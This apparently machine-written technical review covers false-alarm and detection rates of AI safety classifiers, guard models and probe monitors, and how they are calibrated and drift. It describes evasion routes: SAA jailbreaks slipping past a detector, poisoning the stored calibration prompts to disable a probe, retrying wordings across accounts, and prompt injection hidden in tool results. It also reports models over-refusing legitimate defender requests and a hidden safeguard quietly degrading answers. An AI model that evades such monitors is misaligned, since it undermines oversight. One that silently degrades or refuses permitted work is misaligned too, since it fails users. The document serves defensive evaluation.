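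According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

At launch, a separate safeguard made Fable give worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed within days to make these interventions visible. In the apology quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false alarms, because attackers couldn't probe them as easily. It called this "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one, since the user may rely on the bad answer and has no reason to try another model. A hidden safeguard can therefore do more harm in total even if it has fewer false alarms.

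### When the model itself refuses defenders

Removing a classifier wouldn't end false alarms for security professionals, because chatbots also refuse requests on their own. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the data company Scale of 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, and language models refused 12.2% of them outright. Because these refusals came from the models rather than a classifier, operators had no threshold to raise.

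| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Every request was legitimate, so the 12.2% is a false-alarm rate for this group of users. It is far higher than any rate an operator would accept for general traffic, but it would barely change the average over that traffic. If this group sent 1 in every 1,000 requests, refusing 12.2% of them would add only about 0.012 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate.

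The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Some of that difference may reflect the tasks, since malware analysis can hardly avoid such words. When the researchers removed statements that the work was authorized from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the models treated a claim of permission as a sign of danger, and recommends that operators verify authorization through the system instead of relying on users' claims in a prompt.

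## Measuring a low false-alarm rate and keeping it in use

Once an operator has set a limit on the false-alarm rate, someone has to check that the classifier meets it. A test set gives only an estimate of that rate, and at strict limits the estimate depends on a handful of false alarms.

### How many harmless cases a limit needs

A filter that raises no false alarms on 250 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate above 1%. If the true rate is *F* and the prompts are independent, the chance of no false alarms in *n* prompts is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. For 250 prompts the bound is 1.2%, so a test of that size cannot establish a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, even if it produces no false alarms.

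Each false alarm raises the bound. For 1,000 harmless cases, the bounds are:

| False alarms | Measured rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

With 1,000 cases, an evaluator can claim a rate below 1% only if the filter flags four or fewer.

These bounds assume independent cases. A thousand prompts made by rewording a hundred questions provide less evidence than a thousand separate questions would, because a filter that wrongly flags one version of a question will probably flag the others. Ten attempts by an agent at the same task have the same problem, so *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* counts tasks instead of attempts.

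### A threshold that keeps the true rate under the limit

The simple way to set a threshold for a 1% limit is to allow 10 false alarms among 1,000 harmless cases. This keeps the measured rate within the limit, but the true rate will exceed 1% about 58% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a 5% limit. About half of the thresholds broke the limit, and cross-validation did no better.

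Their solution is to allow fewer false alarms in the sample, by an amount that depends on how confident the designer wants to be:

1. Set aside *n* harmless cases that played no part in training, and score them.
2. Consider a threshold that leaves *j* of these scores above it. Let *c* be the unknown score that exactly a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds.
3. The threshold breaks the limit only if it is below *c*. In that case, at most *j* of the *n* scores are above *c*.
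4. Each score has a chance α of being above *c*, so the probability of *j* or fewer is the binomial sum of C(*n*, *i*) αⁱ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *j*.
5. Choose the largest *j* for which this sum is at most 5%, or whatever risk the designer accepts.

Statisticians call a score picked by its rank an order statistic. The method does not assume any particular distribution of scores. With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% limit, *j* is 4, so the threshold is the fifth-highest harmless score instead of the eleventh-highest.

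If the sample is small, even its highest score may be too low a threshold. With *j* = 0, the sum is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the designer needs at least log(0.05) / log(1 − α) harmless cases for 95% confidence.

| Limit | Minimum number of harmless cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

In one test of web agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. Even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29, so the monitor had no threshold and never raised an alarm. Its measured false-alarm rate was zero, but the paper rightly does not count this as a success.

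A designer with too few cases can assume a shape for the distribution instead. Tong and colleagues (2020) derive a threshold for normally distributed data that has no minimum sample size. They apply it to a lung cancer data set with 31 patients in the class whose error rate they want to limit. Without the assumption, a 5% limit would need 59. The assumption is risky for safety classifiers because it matters most among the highest scores, where there are few cases to check it. For example, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe caught fewer than half as many prompts as would be expected if its scores were normally distributed.

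### What the uncertainty does to the detection rate

The minimum sample size is enough to set a safe threshold, but not to ensure a good detection rate. In the earlier two-normals example, the detector catches 75% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. The order-statistic rule usually gives a lower detection rate, which depends heavily on luck when the sample is small.

| Harmless cases | False alarms allowed in the sample | True detection rate, 9 times in 10 |
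|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 28% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 55% to 74% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 71% to 75% |

With 299 cases, the single highest-scoring harmless prompt sets the threshold. If that prompt's score is unusually high, the detector misses most harmful cases. *Reasoning's Razor* reports zero detection on some small data sets, and this may be the reason.

An evaluator who reports a detection rate at a 1% limit has a similar problem. The harmful cases are a sample, and so are the harmless cases that set the threshold. For large samples, the two sources of error combine approximately as

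SE² = *D*(1 − *D*)/*m* + *L*² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*n*,

where *m* is the number of harmful cases, *n* the number of harmless ones, and *L* the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold. In the example, *L* is 11.9, so an error of 0.3 percentage points in the false-alarm rate moves the detection rate by nearly 4 points.

With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, the 95% interval around a 75% detection rate would be ±2.7 points if the threshold were known exactly. Uncertainty in the threshold widens it to ±7.8. Collecting ten times as many harmful cases narrows it only to ±7.4, while collecting ten times as many harmless cases, which are also much easier to find, narrows it to ±3.6. An interval that treats the threshold as fixed is appropriate if the operator will use that threshold, but then the false-alarm rate needs its own interval.

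Tong, Feng and Li show both kinds of uncertainty in one plot. The horizontal axis shows limits that the true false-alarm rate stays under with a chosen confidence. At each limit, a vertical line runs from a lower to an upper bound on the detection rate, and together the lines form a band. One detector is clearly better than another only at limits where its whole band is above the other's. In their comparison of two methods for identifying high-risk cancer patients, the bands overlapped at every limit, so neither method was clearly better.

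### What unlabeled traffic can tell

An operator with live traffic has far more cases than any test set, but doesn't know which are harmful. The flag rate still limits the false-alarm rate. Flags on harmless cases are part of all flags, so (1 − π)*F* can't exceed the flag rate *q*, and

*F* ≤ *q* / (1 − π).

To bound the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, the operator needs only a rough upper limit on the base rate π. If the flag rate is 0.05%, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.0505% when 1% of traffic is harmful, and at most 0.056% even when 10% is. The sampling error is also small, because ten million exchanges at this flag rate produce about 5,000 flags, enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 3% of its value. This is why Anthropic's researchers could set thresholds on WildChat without labeling it.

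The bound is loose when most flags are correct. Reviewers can tighten it by labeling a random sample of flagged cases to estimate precision. The false-alarm rate is then *q* × (1 − precision) / (1 − π). If 40% of flags are correct, a flag rate of 0.05% means a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%.

Unlabeled traffic is much less useful for estimating the detection rate. Correct flags are only a subset of all flags, so the detection rate is at most *q*/π, the flag rate divided by the base rate. If the operator somehow knew that 0.1% of traffic was harmful, a flag rate of 0.05% would show that the filter missed at least half of it. But this limit is useless when the base rate is no higher than the flag rate, and finding the missed cases requires searching through everything the filter let through.

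### Wrong labels

More data doesn't correct wrong labels. If a share *e* of the cases labeled harmless are really harmful, the measured false-alarm rate is (1 − *e*)*F* + *eD*, where *F* is the true false-alarm rate and *D* is the detection rate. A good detector flags most of these mislabeled cases, and the evaluator counts each one as a false alarm. These errors matter little at a 10% limit but can account for most of the measured false alarms at a 0.1% limit.

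In the two-normals example, suppose 1 in 200 of the cases labeled harmless is actually an ordinary harmful one.

| Limit on the measured false-alarm rate | Detection rate with correct labels | Detection rate with 1 in 200 mislabeled |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 19% |

At the stricter limit, harmful cases mislabeled as harmless account for nearly all the allowed false alarms, so the evaluator sets the threshold far too high. Mislabeling harmless cases as harmful makes the measured detection rate too low, because a good detector doesn't flag them.

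*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that public English benchmarks label many apparently harmless prompts as harmful. The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard model disagreed with the benchmark and judged the benchmark wrong in 731. They considered 77% of the model's apparent misses mislabeled, but only 3% of its apparent false alarms. Prompts labeled harmful included "Tell me a joke about men" and a request to write a plan for world domination.

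Correcting these labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Its false-alarm rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.2%. The number of false alarms hardly changed, but relabeling some cases as harmless increased the total number of harmless cases, which is the denominator of the false-alarm rate.

Some of the examples are convincing, but the size of the correction is less so. The developers relabeled the cases themselves, using the same written rules that had guided the model's training data. A model trained on those rules will tend to agree with labels based on them, which accounts for part of the improvement. The developers also reviewed only the cases where the model disagreed with the benchmark. If the benchmark labeled a harmless joke as harmful and the model flagged it, the case counted as a correct detection, though with a corrected label it would be a false alarm. Reviewing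 only failures can therefore make both error rates look better than a full relabeling would. The paper calls its corrected figures conservative because many failures were never reviewed, but that reasoning leaves out the successes, which weren't reviewed either.

A fairer check would have outside reviewers label a random sample of all cases without seeing the model's verdict. If the false-alarm limit is very low, they should also add to the sample every harmless case that scores near or above the threshold, since those few cases determine the result.

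### Rates that don't carry over

Even a carefully measured false-alarm rate applies only to the traffic it was measured on. The smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts in English, 16% in a group of European languages and Hebrew, 23% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 69% in Indian and Nepali languages. The developers had tried to prevent this by balancing the training data by language, after an earlier version learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. A single threshold set on English prompts would make the filter nearly unusable for someone writing in Hindi.

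Even within one benchmark, the false-alarm rate can differ between the cases used to set a threshold and the cases used to test it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports this for AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The thresholds were meant to keep the false-alarm rate on safe attempts at or below 10%, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0% for two monitors. The order-statistic guarantee doesn't cover this, because it requires both sets of cases to come from the same distribution.

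### When the underlying model changes

Activation probes have an extra weakness, because updating the underlying language model changes their inputs. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of ordinary public updates. They trained a linear probe on the old version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied both unchanged to the new version.

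The study included 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, all to models with at most 9 billion parameters. In most of the first nine comparisons, the developer had turned a base model into a chat model. The other nine covered later changes, such as a new version of a chat model or the next stage of its training, and the researchers chose them by a rule fixed in advance. To reduce noise from the choice of threshold cases, they redivided the harmless prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

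| | First nine | Other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at least doubled | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Changed by less than a factor of two | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| At least halved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The false-alarm rate rose most when Mistral 7B went from base model to chat model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the area under the ROC curve barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection also nearly doubled, from 40% to 79%, because the update raised scores generally. In the one comparison where false alarms fell sharply, between two versions of Mistral's chat model, detection fell from 74% to 37%. The area fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so an operator watching it would have missed both the rise in false alarms in the first case and the loss of detection in the second.

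A shift in the scores explains most of this. If an update raises every score in the two-normals example by one standard deviation, the order of the cases and the area stay the same, but the old threshold flags 9% of harmless cases instead of 1%. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores predicted the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests in the second group. Among the tests where the rate really changed, the share was lower, at 17 of 22.

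The difference between the two groups doesn't show that updates to chat models are safer. In the first group, the researchers gave chat models plain text without the formatting they normally receive, which may have caused some of the shift. The first group also had no preset selection rule. A more cautious conclusion is that the threshold sometimes remains valid after an update and sometimes doesn't, and that you can't tell which from the area under the curve.

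*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studied the ranking of cases rather than the threshold. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, left most probes intact, but fine-tuning often damaged them. The information a probe needs usually survived, but no longer in the direction the probe measured. The paper recommends checking probes again whenever a model's weights change. That advice also applies to Shire and Kim's results, but the check has to include the false-alarm rate. None of their 18 comparisons counted as damaged under the paper's criteria, which are based on a large drop in area.

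#### Simulated drift

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarizing each text. They then altered the embeddings to imitate a model update. At a drift of about 2%, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator monitoring confidence might not have noticed the failure.

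The alterations were artificial, and "2%" understates the random noise. By the paper's formula, each embedding has length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of its 896 coordinates. The noise's total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns a typical embedding by about 31 degrees, not the 1 degree the paper gives, so the classifier's failure isn't surprising.

The researchers also tried adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This should shift all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave the area almost unchanged, so the collapse they report is hard to explain. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and the ones Shire and Kim tested did. No area changed by more than 0.006, although thresholds often failed. The simulation is a good reason to test a classifier after an update, but it doesn't show that small updates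 usually destroy it.

### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to keep the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, run them through the updated model, and reset the threshold from the new scores. Shire and Kim report this repair in nine comparisons, where it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The operator needs no new labels and doesn't have to retrain the probe.

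Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but can't improve how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. After the Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40%. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. If users have changed as well as the model, a threshold reset on old prompts may give a different false-alarm rate on current ones.

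The stored prompts also need protection, because anyone who can put a few harmful prompts among them can nearly disable the filter. In another test, the researchers replaced ten of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones. A 1% limit allows ten flags, and the ten harmful prompts took up all of them. This raised the threshold so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts in every comparison.

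An operator could avoid storing prompts by choosing the threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before. This works only if the harmful share of traffic stays the same. During an attack, the method raises the threshold just when more of the traffic is harmful. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% between the two measurements, the false-alarm rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only about 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

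### Risk control

Risk control is a general method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee about its error rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that check an answer while a model is writing it. The monitor scores the text at every step and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. A false alarm is any alarm during a safe answer, so the guarantee covers the whole answer, not just one step.

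The method comes in two strengths. The weaker one limits the average false-alarm rate over many possible calibration sets, the labeled cases used to choose the threshold. The designer picks the most lenient threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *n* is the number of safe answers in the calibration set. The stronger one works like the order-statistic rule, keeping the true rate under the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, though Schirmer and colleagues use a different statistical bound. With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% limit, the choices are:

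| Rule | False alarms allowed | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate at most 1% | 10 | 58% |
| Average rate at most 1% | 9 | 46% |
| At most 1% with 95% confidence (order statistic) | 4 | 3% |

The weaker guarantee gives little assurance to an operator who will use a single calibration set. It is more useful to a company that calibrates many filters and cares about the total number of false alarms. It also needs only 99 harmless cases for a 1% limit, while the stronger guarantee needs 299.

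In tests on mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful answers, the simple threshold was competitive with more elaborate monitors and usually raised alarms earlier. False alarms stayed within the limits, but the detection rate depended on the classifier that supplied the scores. It was close to 100% with a classifier trained for the specific data set, but below 80% when Llama Guard scored the conversations from human testers.

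Both guarantees assume that the calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A model update breaks this assumption because the old scores come from a different model. An operator can restore it by rescoring the calibration prompts with the updated model and repeating the procedure, provided the prompts still represent current traffic. Each recalibration also adds a chance of exceeding the false-alarm limit. At 95% confidence, an operator who recalibrates independently 20 times has up to a 64% chance of exceeding the limit at least once, so frequent updates call for higher confidence each time.

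### Why the detection rate is harder to guarantee

The same mathematics can limit the miss rate if the designer calibrates on harmful cases instead of harmless ones, and Schirmer and colleagues use it for both purposes. But the guarantee would then require future attacks to look like a random draw from past attacks, and attackers have a strong incentive to make new attacks different.

An operator can keep the false-alarm rate low by sampling harmless traffic and correcting the threshold, but attackers look for whatever the filter misses. For example, an attacker could use only SAA jailbreaks against the jailbreak detector MTK on Llama 3, which caught almost none of them at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. MTK's average detection rate of 74% over all 12 jailbreak families wouldn't help the operator predict how often that attacker would succeed.

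Attackers can also learn by trial and error. If a filter catches 90% of the ways to word a request, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 22 wordings has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. The filter would flag about 20 of the 22, but the attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts, or practice on a copy of the filter if its weights are public.

A confidence interval doesn't cover any of this. If a filter catches 900 of 1,000 attacks, the interval of about 88% to 92% describes how the filter would do on more attacks collected in the same way. Shire and Kim exclude attackers who adapt to the defense from their study, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* makes no claim about such attackers. A detection rate is still useful for comparing filters on the same attacks. To estimate what a determined person could do, evaluators have to let skilled testers attack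 the actual filter, and report how long the testers tried and how much they were told about it.

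## What published evaluations report, and whether it matches deployment

In most of the recent evaluations listed below, about half the test cases are harmful. None of them reports both the detection rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate and the precision at a realistic base rate.

Three of the evaluations compare guard models. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 models on toxic and harmful text. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 on prompts, answers and the reasoning that models write before answering. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 on queries based on AI regulations, in 13 language settings. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to override a model's instructions.

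The other rows cover monitors for AI agents. LlamaFirewall is Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audits earlier evaluations and reports its own tests.

| Evaluation | Harmful share of test set | Main measures | Detection at a fixed low false-alarm rate | Deployment base rate used |
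|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | 55% | recall | no | no |
| Wu and colleagues | 57% of prompts, 46% of reasoning, 45% of answers | F1 | no | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 50% of queries | F1 | no | no |
| Akinrele and Gowda | 73% in one set, 50% in three | macro-F1, fixed-rate detection | at 1%, 5% and 10% | no |
| LlamaFirewall | not comparable | attack success, usefulness | at 1% | no |
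| *PreAct-Bench* | 50% | F1 | no | 8% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | 50% and 85% | AUROC, precision | no | 1% to 10% |

### A ranking by recall

Harsh and colleagues rank guard models by recall (the detection rate) because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. A model that flagged everything would rank first. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published recall, precision and share of harmful content.

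| Guard model | Rank | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 1 | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 2 | 77% | 31% |
| ShieldGemma | 11 | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 12 | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 13 | 25% | 7% |

(The paper's confusion matrices agree with the figure for Qwen Guard but imply higher false-alarm rates for the other four.)

Qwen Guard ranks first because of where the researchers set its threshold. It labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and they counted both "unsafe" and "controversial" as flags. If only "unsafe" counted, its detection rate would be 47% at a false-alarm rate of about 7%, and it would rank tenth. It would still have a higher detection rate than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard, with no more false alarms than any of them.

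Flagging "controversial" text raises the detection rate by 37 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 39, so on this test the label is no better than flagging text at random. Harsh and colleagues justify including it partly by its 14-point gain in F1. But random flags can also raise F1 when more than half of the test set is harmful, because more than half of those flags are then correct.

The labels also make these false-alarm rates hard to interpret. All the safe text comes from RealToxicityPrompts, where an automated tool scores text for toxicity, and the researchers treated anything scoring 0.5 or less as safe. Some false alarms may therefore be on fairly unpleasant text. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 would reduce the share of samples labeled unsafe from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen Guard's precision would fall from 97% to 34% even though its verdicts don't change.

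### Rankings by F1

Wu and colleagues find that guard models judge prompts best and reasoning worst, with average F1 scores of 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for answers and 66.3% for reasoning. But F1 also depends on the share of harmful examples, which differs across the three test sets. A model that flagged everything would score about 73% on prompts and 63% on reasoning, almost the same gap as between the guard models' averages. Six of the 18 guard models score below 73% on prompts.

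For the better models, the difference in the share of harmful examples explains much less of the gap. PolyGuard-8B has an F1 of 91.2% on prompts and 82.6% on reasoning. If its error rates on prompts stayed the same while the harmful share fell from 57% to 46%, its F1 would drop by about 2 points. Most of the 8.6-point difference therefore comes from reasoning being harder for it to judge.

The paper describes PolyGuard-8B as well balanced on prompts, with a 9.6% miss rate and a 9.1% false-alarm rate. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Wu and colleagues took their safe prompts from WildChat, which Anthropic's researchers used to set thresholds for a 0.1% flag rate. The two systems aren't directly comparable, because PolyGuard covers many more kinds of harm, but a 9% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a classifier used to refuse requests.

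*BABELSAFE* shows that a good F1 score can hide both problems. Its "seed" queries ask for help breaking a rule taken from a law or policy on AI, and each has a slightly edited harmless version. Its "refined" queries disguise such requests as professional or bureaucratic ones, and their harmless counterparts mention the same prohibited subjects.

| Guard model | Queries | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
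|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | refined | 97% | 19% | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | refined | 72% | under 0.5% | 0.84 | at least 12% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | seed | 34% | 3% | 0.50 | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | seed | 46% | 46% | 0.48 | 0.1% |

(The last column follows from the published rates.)

BabelGuard-7B, the researchers' own model, has the highest F1 on refined queries but flags almost a fifth of the harmless ones. The small version of Llama Guard 3 flags harmful and harmless seed queries equally often, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart. The larger version is 11 times as likely to flag a harmful query as a harmless one, yet its F1 is only slightly higher.

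The harmless queries are difficult by design, so BabelGuard would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. Its training data was also built from the same rules and templates as the test. The labels are too uncertain to measure detection at a strict false-alarm limit. Zhao and colleagues kept only cases on which at least four of five language models agreed, but individual human annotators agreed with those labels 83% of the time for refined queries and 73% for answers.

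F1 is a particularly poor guide for guard models that reason before giving a verdict, because the reasoning can raise accuracy while lowering detection at a low false-alarm rate. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, which writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and compares them. It must end with one of two labels and, for an unsafe prompt, the words that made it unsafe. Training gives the label its own term in the loss so that the much longer reasoning doesn't outweigh it.

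Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER outperforms other guard models, with and without reasoning, on three moderation benchmarks. An operator with a strict false-alarm limit would also need to know how ARBITER ranks the harmless prompts that look most suspicious. An evaluator could use the probability the model gives to "unsafe" to find this out, since the final label alone isn't enough.

### Evaluations at fixed false-alarm rates

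Akinrele and Gowda report detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because most prompts in real traffic are harmless. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on prompts from the same sources and on three sets from new sources. They chose the detectors' default thresholds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts.

| Test prompts | Detector | Macro-F1 | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
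|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | RoBERTa plus rules | 0.954 | 56% | 96% |
| Same sources as training | DeBERTa | 0.935 | 74% | 94% |
| New harmful requests, ordinary instructions | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 34% | 52% |
| New harmful requests, ordinary instructions | RoBERTa plus rules | 0.750 | 46% | 59% |
| Injections, harmless prompts with trigger words | Word frequencies | 0.808 | 23% | 54% |
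| Injections, harmless prompts with trigger words | LLM Guard | 0.454 | 0% | 0.3% |

(RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models. The rules look for signs such as "ignore previous instructions". LLM Guard is an existing security tool that the researchers did not retrain.)

On the first two test sets, macro-F1 is higher for the detector that catches fewer attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the results at 1% on familiar sources are very uncertain, because that test set has only 40 harmless prompts. DeBERTa's detection rate at that false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across three random splits of the data.

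The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm limit also depends on which harmless prompts are in the test set. Those in the last two rows contain words such as "ignore" and "system" that often appear in attacks. LLM Guard catches nothing there at the 1% limit, but on another set of injections, with more conventional harmless prompts, it had the highest detection rate of the detectors compared at both 1% and 5%. An operator whose users rarely write such words would learn more from the second result, while a company that sells security software might learn more from the first.

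The researchers read each detection rate off the ROC curve for its test set, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each test set. This measures how well a detector ranks prompts, but not whether an operator could set a threshold on one kind of traffic and keep false alarms within 1% on another.

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) set its threshold using ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception. At a 1% false-alarm rate on those answers, its activation probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. Ordinary chat is a good choice of harmless data for a monitor that would mostly read ordinary chat. But honest answers in situations that invite deception may score higher on the probe, so the false-alarm rate could be higher there. If 1 answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a 97% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate would give a precision of about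 9%.

### An audit of agent monitors

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of systems that scan the record of an agent's actions for attacks or unusual behavior. In a typical attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them.

| Evaluation | How it detects attacks or anomalies | Share of test cases | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
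| TraceAegis | rules about normal behavior | about 50% | precision, recall, F1, accuracy |
| Praetor | model of permitted action sequences | classes scored separately | attack success, harmless tasks failed |
| Agent-Sentry | classifier or rules, then a language model | 39%; 81% in a second set | F1, both error rates |
| AgentDrift | simple features, as a check on a benchmark | 44% | F1, AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve |
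| DriftNet | neural network reading each step | 45% | precision, recall, F1 |
| Trajectory Guard | network that learns to reconstruct traces | 46% | precision, recall, F1 |
| MCPShield | networks and simpler classifiers | 50%, 69% and 86% | AUROC, F1, false-alarm rate |
| Skynet | network trained on harmless traces | 17% to 59% | accuracy, F1, ROC curves |
| TrajAD | fine-tuned language model | 50% | precision, recall, F1 |
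| SentinelAgent | action graph and a language model | none given | descriptive only |
| LlamaFirewall | prompt classifier and a language model | none given | attack success, recall at 1% |

Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share to measure performance when attacks were rare. Six of the eleven evaluations did not test a detector on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only in part. Only Praetor's evaluation included attackers who adapt to the defense. The researchers found these evaluations through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some.

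#### From AUROC to precision

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests of detectors on *AgentDrift*, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent records. The main test set had 831 attacks and 825 harmless records, 225 of them deliberately difficult. For most detectors, they set the threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, then calculated precision for a service where 2% of sessions contain a successful attack.

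The evaluation included AlignmentCheck, a monitor from LlamaFirewall that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. The evaluation tested AlignmentCheck with two language models and used the monitor's own yes-or-no verdicts.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5.4% | 294 |
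| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 58 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 324 |

The detector that uses behavior and tool counts has an AUROC of 0.879. On the test set, 80% of its alarms would be correct. At a 2% attack rate, only 7.6% would be correct, with about 12 false alarms for every correct one. At a 0.1% attack rate, 0.4% would be correct.

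A stricter threshold would improve these figures but detect fewer attacks. The researchers chose a threshold that catches most attacks, so weak detectors raise many false alarms. Comparing all the detectors at the same false-alarm rate would be more useful to an operator with a limited review team.

Precision depends as much on the kind of harmless sessions as on the attack rate. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records but 39% of the difficult ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if every harmless session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were difficult. Lowering the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would reduce precision by the same amount, so an operator needs to know what kind of harmless sessions a published precision figure is based on.

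The researchers also report average precision recalculated for a chosen attack rate, using Siblini and colleagues' method. At a 2% attack rate, the Llama version of AlignmentCheck scores 0.089 and the behavior-only detector scores 0.152. But when both thresholds are set to flag 80% of training attacks, AlignmentCheck has the higher precision, 8.3% compared with 5.4%. The ranking changes because average precision also covers other thresholds.

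#### New tools and a new benchmark

A detector trained on one set of tools will eventually be applied to agents that use others. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of some tools at test time. The sequence detector outperformed the behavior-only detector until the share of recognized tool calls fell below about half. With no recognized tools, its AUROC dropped from 0.936 to 0.674, while the behavior-only detector's stayed at 0.830.

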